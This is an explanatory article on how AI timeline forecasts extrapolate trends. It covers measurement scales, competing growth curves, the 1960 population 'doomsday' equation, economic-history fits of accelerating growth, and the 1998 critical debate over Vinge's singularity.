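# Criticism of AI timeline extrapolation: defining what is measured and supplying evidence for the growth hypothesis

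## What a forecaster must specify before extending a trend

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level, such as the ability to do most of the work people are now paid for. Forecasters often use trend extrapolation, which means plotting a measure of past progress against time, fitting a curve to the points, and extending it until it reaches that level. Engineers project the price of solar panels this way, and physicists have tried it on the world's population. Extrapolation is harder for AI because forecasters don't agree on what to measure, and a small change in the assumed curve can move the forecast date by decades or change the prediction from steady to explosive growth.

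Critics of these forecasts have asked forecasters to define the *progress variable*, the quantity they are plotting, and to state its units. They have also asked for evidence for the *growth hypothesis*, the claim about how that variable will grow and why. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, built a set of tools for judging AI forecasts around similar concerns. They count only falsifiable statements as predictions. One of their examples is a forecast of an AI "Omega point" in 2040, where a reader must first work out what would count as an Omega point. They also ask why any pattern should continue into the future, even Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

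### From a reading to the thing that matters

Suppose a school wants to know which pupils will make good engineers, and it has only their marks from a maths exam. It has to make two inferences. The first is from the mark to what the exam measures, roughly the ability to answer questions of that sort, though luck or a bad night's sleep can also affect the mark. The second is from that ability to engineering talent, for which the exam is a *proxy*, something measurable that stands in for what the school cares about. Both inferences can be fairly loose if the school only wants to rank its pupils. A pupil with 60 marks is probably better at maths than a pupil with 40, and would probably make a better engineer. Claims about amounts need much tighter links, so these marks don't justify concluding that the first pupil is 50% better.

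METR, a research non-profit, times software engineers on a set of tasks and then estimates each AI system's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the system completes with 50% probability. The time horizon is well defined for METR's 228 tasks, but whether it measures "AI capability" is a question of what statisticians call construct validity. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) lists several questions to check. Do the tasks resemble real work? Can one number for the system and one for the task adequately describe how the system performs on that task? Does "human time" mean the same thing from task to task? Does it predict how hard a task is for an AI, and does it do so at the same rate all along the scale?

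A proxy can also miss abilities that do not yet exist. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, recalls a table of important AI capabilities that the researcher Andrew Ng published in 2016. The table omits programming, mathematics, image generation and question answering. Erdil concludes that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks AI systems already do at some minimal level, but a poor one for tasks they cannot do at all.

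### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

What a forecaster can validly infer from a curve depends on the kind of scale on its vertical axis. The standard classification comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) sorts scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing what they represent.

An *ordinal scale* shows which of two things is greater but not by how much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example of the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, which runs from 1 to 10. The gap between 3 and 4 on that scale has no fixed relation to the gap between 8 and 9, and any relabelling that kept the order would work equally well. On an *interval scale*, such as Celsius, each unit is the same amount, so the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30. But the zero in Celsius is a convention,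 so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A *ratio scale* adds a true zero, as Kelvin does for temperature and hours do for duration, and "twice as much" is meaningful only on a scale of this kind.

Exam marks form a ratio scale when they count correct answers, but they give little more than an order when used to measure ability. A 1959 table by Stevens, which *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces, lists raw scores as ordinal. By his test, a scale is not even an interval scale if it still serves its purpose after someone squares or cubes all its values. Stevens tolerated some rule-breaking because averages of ordinal data often lead to useful results, and Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to the way later users applied his classes in data analysis. Extrapolation needs only a narrow part of the theory, the requirement for equal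 units, because a slope is a number of units per year and has no meaning if the units differ in size.

In a hypothetical series, the longest task an AI system can finish grows from 1 hour to 2, 4 and 8 hours over three years, then doubles again in the fourth. The table gives the series in raw hours (h), in doublings (the base-2 logarithm of h), and in two other transformations. All four columns rank the years in the same order.

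| Year | Hours (h) | Doublings (log₂ h) | 1/(4 − log₂ h) | h/(h + 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | infinite | 0.80 |

Progress accelerates when measured in hours but follows a straight line when measured in doublings. The fourth column shoots up in year 4, while the last is already slowing towards a ceiling of 1. If the forecaster cares about hours themselves, perhaps to predict how long a job a machine can be given, the second column is the right one and growth is exponential. If hours are only a stand-in for ability, and we know only that more hours go with more ability, then the series gives no reason to prefer any column, and whether progress is "accelerating" or "slowing" depends on the choice of axis.

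Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard METR's tasks are for 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. A system therefore needs much less improvement to extend its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equal on METR's logarithmic chart.

### Four growth formulas

The forecaster first chooses a progress variable, x, and then a growth hypothesis, which is a rule for how fast x changes. Four rules cover most AI forecasts. In each, x₀ is the starting value of x and t is the time since the start.

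- Linear: dx/dt = a, so x = x₀ + a·t. The same amount arrives every year.
- Exponential: dx/dt = a·x, so x = x₀·e^(a·t). The doubling time is constant, at 0.693/a.
- Logistic: dx/dt = k·x·(1 − x/L), so x = L/(1 + (L/x₀ − 1)·e^(−k·t)). Growth is nearly exponential while x is small, is fastest at L/2, and then fades as x approaches the ceiling L. The result is an S-curve.
- Hyperbolic: dx/dt = a·x^(1+b), with b greater than zero. The larger x becomes, the shorter its doubling time.

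Hyperbolic growth has a peculiar consequence, and a few lines of algebra show where it comes from. Move everything containing x to one side:

x^(−1−b) dx = a dt

Integrate from the start to time t:

(x₀^(−b) − x^(−b))/b = a·t

and rearrange:

x^(−b) = x₀^(−b) − a·b·t

The right-hand side falls steadily and reaches zero at a definite moment. Since b is positive, x^(−b) can approach zero only if x grows without limit. The formula therefore reaches infinity at the time

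T = 1/(a·b·x₀^b)

With x₀ = 1, a = 0.1 per year and b = 1, T is 10 years. The quantity doubles after 5 years, again after another 2.5, then after 1.25, and these shrinking intervals add up to 10. An exponential with the same starting rate would reach only 2.7 in year 10. Johansen and Sornette (2001) point out in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population, economic and financial indices* that any positive b, however small, produces a blow-up. A smaller b only delays it. No physical quantity becomes infinite, so a blow-up date shows only that the rule must stop holding by then. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a rule of this kind to world population and got a blow-up date in November 2026.

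### Why early data fit several curves

The four rules give very different forecasts, but a forecaster who has only the early points may be unable to choose between three of them. In this example, every curve starts at x₀ = 1 with an initial growth rate of about 10% a year, the hyperbola has b = 0.1, and the logistic curve has a ceiling of 50.

| Year | Linear | Logistic | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
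|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.63 | 1.65 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.63 | 2.72 | 2.87 |
| 50 | 6 | 38 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 100 | 11 | 50 | 22,026 | infinite |

After ten years, the straight line no longer fits the data. The other three curves lie within about 9% of one another, so with measurement errors of that size, any of them will fit.

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains that early points on an S-curve reveal much about the growth rate k but almost nothing about whatever will eventually slow the growth. The paper constructs a family of S-curves that are exactly exponential until they reach half the ceiling, so even infinitely many perfect measurements from the early phase would leave the ceiling unknown. Noise also biases the fit, so that fitted turning points tend to land near the present and fitted ceilings near twice the current level. The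 survey *Forecasting* (2020) describes the same tendency for fitted curves to flatten as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows. An S-curve fit that places the slowdown near the present is therefore poor evidence of a slowdown. One failed forecast that Sandberg and colleagues list is a July 2020 paper's prediction of 14.12 million total COVID-19 infections worldwide. The count was at least ten times higher by the following year.

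Forecasts of explosive growth have the same problem. Johansen and Sornette found that many hyperbolic curves, with different blow-up dates, fitted their series about equally well. For world population, curves with dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 all captured the acceleration. Fitting the date by computer gave 2078, and a more elaborate formula gave 2052, plus or minus ten years.

### Evidence for a growth hypothesis

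A close fit to past data is the easiest support to obtain. It can eliminate a plainly wrong rule, such as the straight line in the table above, but not much more, because a formula with enough adjustable parameters will fit almost any series. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six proposed laws of falling cost on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. The paper dropped one law from the comparison because it fitted the past well but made large and erratic errors on later years.

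Outperforming rival curves is better evidence for a trend, provided that the rivals are serious and the comparison is fair. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons and got a turning point in June 2025, already in the past. The S-curve's squared error was about one-twelfth that of METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues measured error in raw time, where the few longest horizons dominate, while METR had fitted its line to logarithms. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. Here too, the choice of scale determines much of the result. They also built a model with separate S-curves for basic language ability and for reasoning, which stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. They consider it "impossible to rule out either alternative from data alone". The series that Nguyen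 and Fithian reanalysed was still rising exponentially when it ended in May 2026. That is evidence against a turning point in 2025, but the series ends before the two-part model and the exponential diverge.

A harder test is the *out-of-sample test*, which checks a fitted curve against data that the forecaster did not use to fit it. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, describes a simple case in which Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law to processor data from 1970 to 2014, forecast the years to 2018, and found every actual value inside their error bands. In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), Farmer and Lafond applied the test systematically, forecasting the costs of 53 technologies from past dates using only the data available at each date. Their model treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a steady drift, so shocks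 accumulate and errors grow the further ahead it forecasts. Using solar data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that residential solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a proportionally much wider range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

Passing such a test shows that a method has worked over a particular length of time for a particular kind of quantity. Four years of accurate forecasts are weak evidence that a method will work over forty. The cost studies also had dozens of comparable histories and a variable, money per unit, with a true zero and equal intervals, advantages that AI forecasters mostly lack.

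A forecaster must also specify the mechanism, the process that produces the growth, because knowing it can make it possible to predict when a trend will break, which the curve alone cannot do. Moore's law, in its general form, says that costs fall exponentially with time. Wright's law says that they fall with cumulative production, usually on the theory that producers learn from experience. Nagy and colleagues found that the two laws forecast almost equally well, because production had grown exponentially for almost every technology in their data. If production stalled, however, costs would stop falling under Wright's law but keep falling under Moore's. Choosing between them therefore requires measuring production as well as cost.

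Partial knowledge of the mechanism also helps. In a simulation by Sandberg and colleagues, fitting five noisy early points gave an average ceiling of 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. The true ceiling was 1, though individual runs varied widely. But a proposed mechanism is still a hypothesis. Erdil estimates the chance of human-level AI by 2030 from the computation needed to find an algorithm as good as the brain's. He spreads his probability for that requirement evenly over about fifteen powers of ten and expects the world to cover three of them by 2030. This gives about 20%, which he halves to allow for error in the model. He regards the result as conservative. The estimate depends mostly on the even spread, which reflects ignorance of the requirement rather than a measurement of it.

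When a series is too short to test and its mechanism is unknown, the forecaster is left with analogy, which means grouping the case with others that look similar and expecting it to behave as they did. Farmer and Lafond do this openly when they assume that all 53 technologies follow one kind of random process, and they can check the assumption against the record. Armstrong and colleagues complain that forecasters more often justify the grouping only by its general plausibility. As a check, Armstrong and colleagues suggest imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the pattern would survive. Moore's law does well on this check, at least wherever a technological civilization with free markets endures. The economist Robin Hanson's sequence of great transformations, from hunting to farming to industry, does badly because each could easily have come much earlier or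 later.

Forecasts of peak oil show how a reasonable analogy can fail. Output from individual regions has often risen and fallen along a bell-shaped curve, and in 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert used such a curve to predict that US production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. Sandberg and colleagues report that later forecasters repeatedly predicted an imminent world peak. Although the data were plentiful and the supply of oil is certainly finite, world production was still rising when they wrote in 2021.

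## The population equation that reached infinity in November 2026

World population is about as well defined as a progress variable can be, because it counts people, has equal units and a true zero, and doesn't have to serve as a proxy for anything else. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, proposed a growth hypothesis for it in *Science* in November 1960. Their paper, *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*, was named for the date on which their equation gave an infinite population, and the actual population on that date was about 8.3 billion.

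### Building the equation

Biologists often assume that crowding slows a population down. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so the growth rate per fly falls as their numbers rise, and the population follows an S-curve up to a ceiling. Von Foerster and his co-authors accepted this for species that communicate poorly. Humans, they argued, can form coalitions, and with enough communication the whole species acts like a single player in a game against nature. More people would then mean better technology and safer lives, and the growth rate per person (births minus deaths) would go up with the population instead of down. They wrote this as

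growth rate = a₀·N^(1/k)

where N is the population and a₀ and k are constants to estimate from data. This is the hyperbolic rule with b = 1/k, so the population reaches infinity at a finite date, t₀:

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

The authors searched the literature for estimates of world population, threw out those that seemed to have copied one another, and kept 24, which ran from the time of Christ to the 1950s. A least-squares fit, which picks the constants that make the squared errors as small as possible, gave

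N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The curve typically differed from the population estimates by about 7%. The point 0.87 of the way through 2026 falls on 13 or 14 November, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who calls the exact day a joke and notes that von Foerster's paper gives the date an error of plus or minus five and a half years.

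The authors had expected the growth rate to depend only weakly on population size, but with k so close to 1, it is nearly proportional to the population. The paper also miscalculates the doubling time as 0.445 of the time left until t₀, which comes to 30 years for 1960. The fitted exponent gives 0.503, or about 34 years. Shendruk (2026) repeats the 30-year figure in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*.

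As evidence that its forecast was reliable, "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" calculated that Napoleon, using the population figures of his day, could have predicted doomsday to within 30 years, and Elizabeth I to within 110. This was not a true out-of-sample test, because the formula was chosen using data from the century and a half after Napoleon. The paper also argued that it was extrapolating only 4% beyond its last observation, counting calendar years from the time of Christ. The extrapolation is far larger when measured in doublings, because the equation has the population doubling fewer than five times in the 1,958 years up to 1958 and infinitely many times in the 69 years after.

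The curve, run backwards, puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. The authors treated this as fun and explained that early people could hardly have communicated well enough for the theory to apply. But if the mechanism fails in small populations, it might also fail in large ones, and the paper had no data on communication or cooperation to test this. Its only evidence for the mechanism was the equation's fit to population data. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) records several objections, including the lack of a supporting model and the equation's "suspicious simplicity". The fit also doesn't settle the date. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page where readers can adjust the constants, reports that a doomsday around 2100 with k = 1.17 also fits reasonably well.

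### The argument in *Science*

Letters from Robertson, Bond and colleagues appeared in *Doomsday* in March 1961, with an answer from von Foerster, Mora and Amiot. Later that year, the demographer Ansley Coale wrote that most of his profession had taken the paper as a joke and that the theory could not withstand scrutiny. According to Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot replied that fertility and mortality alone might describe a fruit fly population but not a human one, and that Coale should find a physicist to help him with the equations. This reply defends the idea that cooperation matters, but it gives no reason to think that cooperation would keep raising the growth rate for another 65 years.

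Anger and jokes were hard to tell apart in this exchange. Drawing on von Foerster's archive, MacEachern (2026) reports in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* that von Foerster wrote a withering rebuttal to one letter, learned at the last minute that the letter was a joke, and hurried to revise his reply before it went to print.

Keay, a physicist in New Zealand, raised a more useful objection in *Future Of The Human Race*, a newspaper article of October 1961. He noted that the theory leaves out the fifteen to twenty years between a person's birth and the birth of that person's children. This delay sets a minimum doubling time, although Keay thought it would only postpone doomsday slightly. The fastest-growing human communities on record have grown by about 4% a year, and the equation requires the whole world to grow faster than that from 2002 onwards. Readers in 1960 could have worked out that growth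 would have to fall short of the equation by about 2002, whatever happened to food, technology or family size.

Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not expect the population to literally reach infinity. Rocha, who discussed the paper with him, writes in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that von Foerster wanted to show that a stationary model was hopeless and that humanity should act on population growth before finite resources forced it to. The 1960 paper supports this reading. Its subtitle makes infinity conditional on the population growing "as it has grown in the last two millenia", and its last section calls for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would bring families down to a little over two children. Von Foerster and his co-authors published another piece in *Science* in 1962, which Umpleby's *Papers on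 World Population* lists as *"Projections" versus "Forecasts" in Human Population Studies*. A projection works out what follows if a trend continues, while a forecast also asserts that it will. Read as a projection, the 1960 paper was never refuted. But it also made a forecast when it expressed "considerable confidence" that technology would keep pace with population growth for at least three more generations.

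### When the population left the curve

The table compares the equation with rounded United Nations and World Bank figures, taking t as the start of each year. The last column is the annual growth rate the equation implies on that date.

| Year | Equation (billions) | Recorded (billions) | Equation's growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 2.5% |
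| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% |
| 2023 | 47 | 8.1 | 26% |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 | 53% |

For about thirty years the equation underestimated the world's population. Stuart Umpleby, a defender of the equation, correctly noted this in *Science* in 1987, in *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. According to Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the population was still above the equation's prediction in 1994. The predicted and actual populations crossed at about that time. By 2000 the prediction was 13% too high, and by 2025 it was almost twelve times the actual population.

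Writers disagree about when the hypothesis failed. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) dates the start of the divergence to within a few years of 1960, *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* says it was evident from the late 1970s, and MacEachern told Gibbs that accuracy began to falter around 1993. Separating the growth rate from the total resolves much of the disagreement. Actual growth peaked at about 2.1% a year in 1968, when the equation predicted 1.7%. It then declined while the predicted rate kept rising, and the two met in the mid-1970s at roughly 1.9%. By then the population was above the curve, and it stayed above it for another twenty years. A check of the total alone in 1987 would therefore still have supported the equation, about a decade after actual growth had fallen below the predicted rate.

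Plotting one divided by the population against time makes the break easier to see. On a hyperbola with k = 1, this value falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the blow-up date. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) plots it using modern estimates going back to 10,000 BCE. The points from about 1800 to 2000 lie close to a line that reaches zero in 2030, only a few years from the date predicted in 1960, but the points after 2000 bend away from that line.

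The curve failed because people had fewer children. Food supply kept up, much as the authors predicted, and death rates fell. But they wrongly assumed that better living conditions would keep raising the growth rate. Birth rates also fell in country after country, a change demographers call the demographic transition, and by 2026 world population was growing at 0.84% a year. In Gibbs's article, Cohen complains that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing smaller families. The paper discussed smaller families as a policy, but the equation has no term for them.

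S-curves, the usual alternative to the hyperbola, had done no better. *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem* recounts how the biologist Raymond Pearl and others fitted S-curves to human population in the early twentieth century and predicted a series of ceilings, each of which the population passed without leveling off. Given that record, a forecaster in 1960 had reason to prefer the hyperbola.

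Yakovenko now predicts that the population will peak in 2030 at about 8.2 billion. He gets this by adding a cutoff to the hyperbola so that it peaks at the date when it used to reach infinity. The choice of formula therefore sets the date of the peak, and the model contains no information about births or ages. The United Nations, which projects from births, deaths and ages, expects the population to grow until the mid-2080s and reach about 10.3 billion.

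### From people to output

After the demographic transition, better technology no longer led to more children, but more people could still produce more ideas, and several economists have looked for the same acceleration in world output. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* fits world GDP from the year 1 to 1973 almost perfectly with a steeper hyperbola, in which output rises with the inverse square of the time left before the curve reaches infinity. The data series ends around when world growth slowed.

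In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer gave the hypothesis a firmer mechanism in *Population Growth and Technological Change: One Million B.C. to 1990*. He assumed that each person has the same small chance of inventing something and that everyone can use an invention without using it up, so a larger population improves its technology faster. For most of history, gains in technology also soon led to more people, so technology set the size of the population. Together these make the population's growth rate proportional to its size, at least if the returns to research stay constant as knowledge accumulates. Kremer compared growth rates with population levels over a million years and found that each extra billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more annual growth, which is almost exactly the slope implied by the 1960 equation.

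Kremer also ran a test that did not depend on the shape of the curve. When the ice sheets melted, around 10,000 BCE, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island. If larger populations invent more, the larger landmasses should have developed more advanced technology. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology and the densest population, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, in that order, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. Five regions make a small sample, and they differed in crops, animals and climate as well as size. Still, the comparison is evidence about the mechanism, which von Foerster and his colleagues never had. Kremer knew that the population growth rate had stopped rising, and he accounted for this by letting birth rates fall once incomes are high enough.

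Robin Hanson fitted a different shape to estimates of world output over two million years. His 2000 paper, *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes*, found that three periods of steady exponential growth (hunting, farming and industry) described the record well. Output doubled roughly every 250,000 years under hunting and every 900 years under farming, and each new mode grew about a hundred times faster than the last. If the pattern held, another mode might arrive within a century or so and double the economy in days. Hanson called the evidence weak. That seems fair, because the pattern rests on two transitions and, as Armstrong and colleagues objected, either could easily have come at another time.

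David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, written in 2020 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, returned to a single accelerating process and added chance. Earlier fits treated deviations from the curve as errors with no effect on later growth. In Roodman's model, a plague or a run of inventions changes the size of the economy, and growth continues from the new level. He fitted the model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019, and half of its simulated futures reached infinity by 2047. Roodman read the infinity as a sign that the economy is less stable than a constant growth rate suggests, rather than taking it literally. In the last few decades, output grew more slowly than the model predicted, much as population had begun to do half a century before.

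### Ancient data and rival curves

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford, questioned the evidence for this growth hypothesis in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, also from 2020. By singularity he meant growth that, on paper, accelerates towards infinity. His first objection was that nobody knows the world's population in 5000 BCE, or even in 500 CE, accurately enough for these fits. Figures for ancient output are worse, because economic historians mostly get them by multiplying a guessed population by a guessed income. A thousand years of apparent acceleration may therefore come from how someone made the estimates.

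He also argued that a different curve fits the reliable part of the data about as well. Suppose growth was slow and roughly constant for thousands of years, then rose over a few centuries around the Industrial Revolution. A hyperbola would appear to fit both periods, because it is nearly flat for a long time and then steep. But the rise may have been a single event with its own causes, which would give no reason to expect another.

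A defender of the hyperbola can answer that one rule with random shocks is simpler than a list of separate eras, each with its own start date and growth rate. Roodman's model shows that such a rule can accommodate an uneven history, but the shocks also make the model harder to refute, since a large enough one can explain almost any departure from it. Yakovenko's newer fit finds a break around 1700, when the speed of population growth quadrupled. He concludes that the hyperbola ending in 2030 holds only after that date, which favours Garfinkel. Yet he also finds that population growth was speeding up from about 3000 BCE, long before any factories, which a constant rate cannot explain. This finding depends on estimates that Garfinkel distrusts, so it is unlikely to change his mind.

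### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (working paper 2015, journal version 2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked at recent statistics rather than ancient history. He asked what those statistics should show if computing were about to make economic growth rise sharply and keep rising. In his model, the answer depends on how easily information technology can replace other goods in consumption and other inputs in production.

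The first test is whether people spend a growing share of their money on computing as it gets cheaper each year. If they do, the whole economy will gradually come to grow as fast as its computing sector. If they buy only a little more computing, its share of spending shrinks, and slow-growing parts of the economy, such as housing and nursing, hold back total growth. Nordhaus found that spending had not shifted towards the goods whose prices were falling fastest, so this test failed.

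On the production side, he tested for signs that machines were replacing labour. If they were, capital (equipment, buildings and software) should take a growing share of national income and grow relative to output, and computers and software should make up a growing share of capital. Productivity growth should accelerate, and eventually wage growth should too, because in this model the remaining workers have ever more capital to work with. Two of these tests passed. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital had both been rising, but so slowly that extrapolating either trend put the singularity many decades away. Neither productivity growth nor wage growth had accelerated.

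The growth hypothesis can fail Nordhaus's tests long before any predicted date, so testing it doesn't require waiting to see whether a curve reaches infinity. However, the tests depend on his model of substitution and look for gradual changes in national accounts. A technology that suddenly began to replace labour would barely affect those accounts until it was already in use, and his data end before the large language models of the 2020s.

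## Vinge's singularity and the 1998 demand for a measure of progress

Vernor Vinge's 1993 forecast is harder to check than von Foerster's equation, which anyone with census figures could test, even though the forecast came with a date. Vinge was a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he told a NASA-sponsored symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. In 1998, Robin Hanson tried to specify what was supposed to speed up, and by how much.

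### A date from hardware and a speed from evolution

Vinge listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence might appear. A computer might become superhumanly intelligent, or a large network might do so together with its users. People might work so closely with computers that they counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. The first three depend on better computer hardware, which had been improving at a steady rate for decades, and Vinge based his date largely on that trend. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years. So Vinge gave fixed dates, writing that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. In a 2003 note, included in a later version of the essay, *Technological Singularity* (2013), he still thought this range reasonable.

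A hardware trend gives a date only if the forecaster knows how much hardware is needed. Vinge described a 1992 workshop at the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines where participants disagreed about this. A minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain. Most accepted an estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers would match the brain in ten to forty years. Others suspected a single neuron does far more computing than people usually assume, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, a factor of a thousand takes 15 years and a factor of ten billion takes 50, so the same trend line reaches the brain's computing power in 2007 or in 2042. Vinge thought that if the gap was that large, superhuman intelligence might never arrive, because engineers would fail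 to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips and hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s.

Vinge based his expectations for what would happen next on an analogy with evolution. Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests each design by letting it live or die. Humans can imagine the results of an action before taking it, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. Computers would run such simulations faster still, and superhuman minds could then create even more intelligent ones in even less time. Vinge thought that developments people had placed a million years away would probably happen in the next century, and that the change itself might take months or days.

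Vinge based the date of his forecast on a measured quantity, but he had no comparable measurement for the speed of the progress he predicted. His analogy ranks evolution, thought and computing by how fast they solve problems, without giving a unit for comparing all three.

Vinge called the event a singularity because it was a point where existing models would stop working, as they do at a singularity in physics. Nothing in his forecast becomes infinite, whereas von Foerster's population does. When the commentator Peter McCluskey objected in 1998 that the word encouraged apocalyptic thinking, Vinge agreed that its greatest weakness was the suggestion of something "going infinite". He repeated the correction seven years later in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*.

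### Three claims under one word

In 1998 Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Hanson explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about the singularity rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it critically. The invitees included the physicist Freeman Dyson, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the statistician I. J. Good, who had written in 1965 about an "intelligence explosion" of machines designing better machines. Thirteen people sent commentaries, and Vinge responded. An open debate ran from 6 to 20 September on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. Eight of the commentaries later appeared in an anthology as *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (2013), by Brin, Broderick and colleagues.

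The philosopher Nick Bostrom complained in his commentary that writers used "the singularity" to mean at least three different things, which he called Verticality, Superintelligence and Unpredictability. Verticality is the claim that technological development will at some point become extremely fast. Superintelligence is the creation of minds greater than human ones, and Unpredictability is a point beyond which people today cannot foresee anything. Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom could not tell whether all three were part of the definition. He asked whether a singularity would have occurred if superhuman minds existed and technology advanced extremely fast, but people had foreseen the results. Bostrom thought this a purely verbal question, but one worth settling so that people did not misunderstand each other.

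Superintelligence and Verticality also need different evidence, since only Verticality is a growth hypothesis. A superhuman machine that needed fifty years to design a better one would confirm Superintelligence and count against Verticality. Steady improvement in computer chips might make Superintelligence more likely without showing how fast progress would be afterwards.

Bostrom disliked Unpredictability most. He argued that if nobody can know anything about the world after the singularity, nobody has a reason to try to make it a good one. The claim also makes a forecast hard to test, because any outcome is compatible with it. The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that even a dominant AI would face limits that people already understand, such as the speed of light and problems that no computer can solve efficiently.

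Confusion over the word "singularity" continued after the 1998 debate. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings, one of which, infinite progress in finite time, had few if any defenders. Sandberg, who had also written one of the 1998 commentaries, complained that some people dismissed every version as physically impossible because they took the word to mean infinity. A more recent paper, *Against the singularity hypothesis*, says that a singularity hypothesis must specify a quantity, claim that its growth will accelerate, and claim that this acceleration will cause a discontinuity in human history. Vinge's essay emphasizes the discontinuity, while Hanson's criticism was about the quantity and its growth.

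### Hanson's post of 7 September

On the second day of the open debate, Hanson posted *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* (1998). He began by dropping the argument over Unpredictability. Vinge had mostly persuaded him that "unknowable" meant something closer to "qualitatively less understandable", which Hanson found hard to object to.

The remaining question was timing. Hanson wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that humanity's descendants might build superhuman AI if they survived and kept improving their technology for another billion years, and that the resulting world is very hard to imagine today. Vinge, however, expected superhuman AI within a few decades and the transformation within a few years after that. He had allowed that the transition might be slower. Hanson took this as a sign that he was reasonable, but thought Vinge still needed to argue that it would be fast.

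Hanson then looked for that argument and found two passages, one in the 1993 essay and one in Vinge's reply to Bostrom. Both gave the analogy with evolution. Hanson summarized them as the claim that rates of progress "increase with the speed of the processors involved", where a processor can be a brain or a computer. He invited others to offer a better reading.

Testing even this sentence requires a measure of progress. Hanson said it was unclear which measures were valid, so he tried the usual one in economics, the growth rate of world output, and found two historical facts that didn't fit. Growth had sped up enormously over the hundred thousand years that ended about a century ago, though the human brain's speed hadn't changed. Over the past century, computers had become vastly faster without much increase in growth.

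The first fact, that growth accelerated for a long time while brains stayed the same, shows that something other than processor speed can raise growth, perhaps the number of brains, as in Kremer's model. Vinge could accept that and still expect faster processors to help. The second fact is a bigger problem for his argument because processor speed rose by a huge factor and output growth hardly changed.

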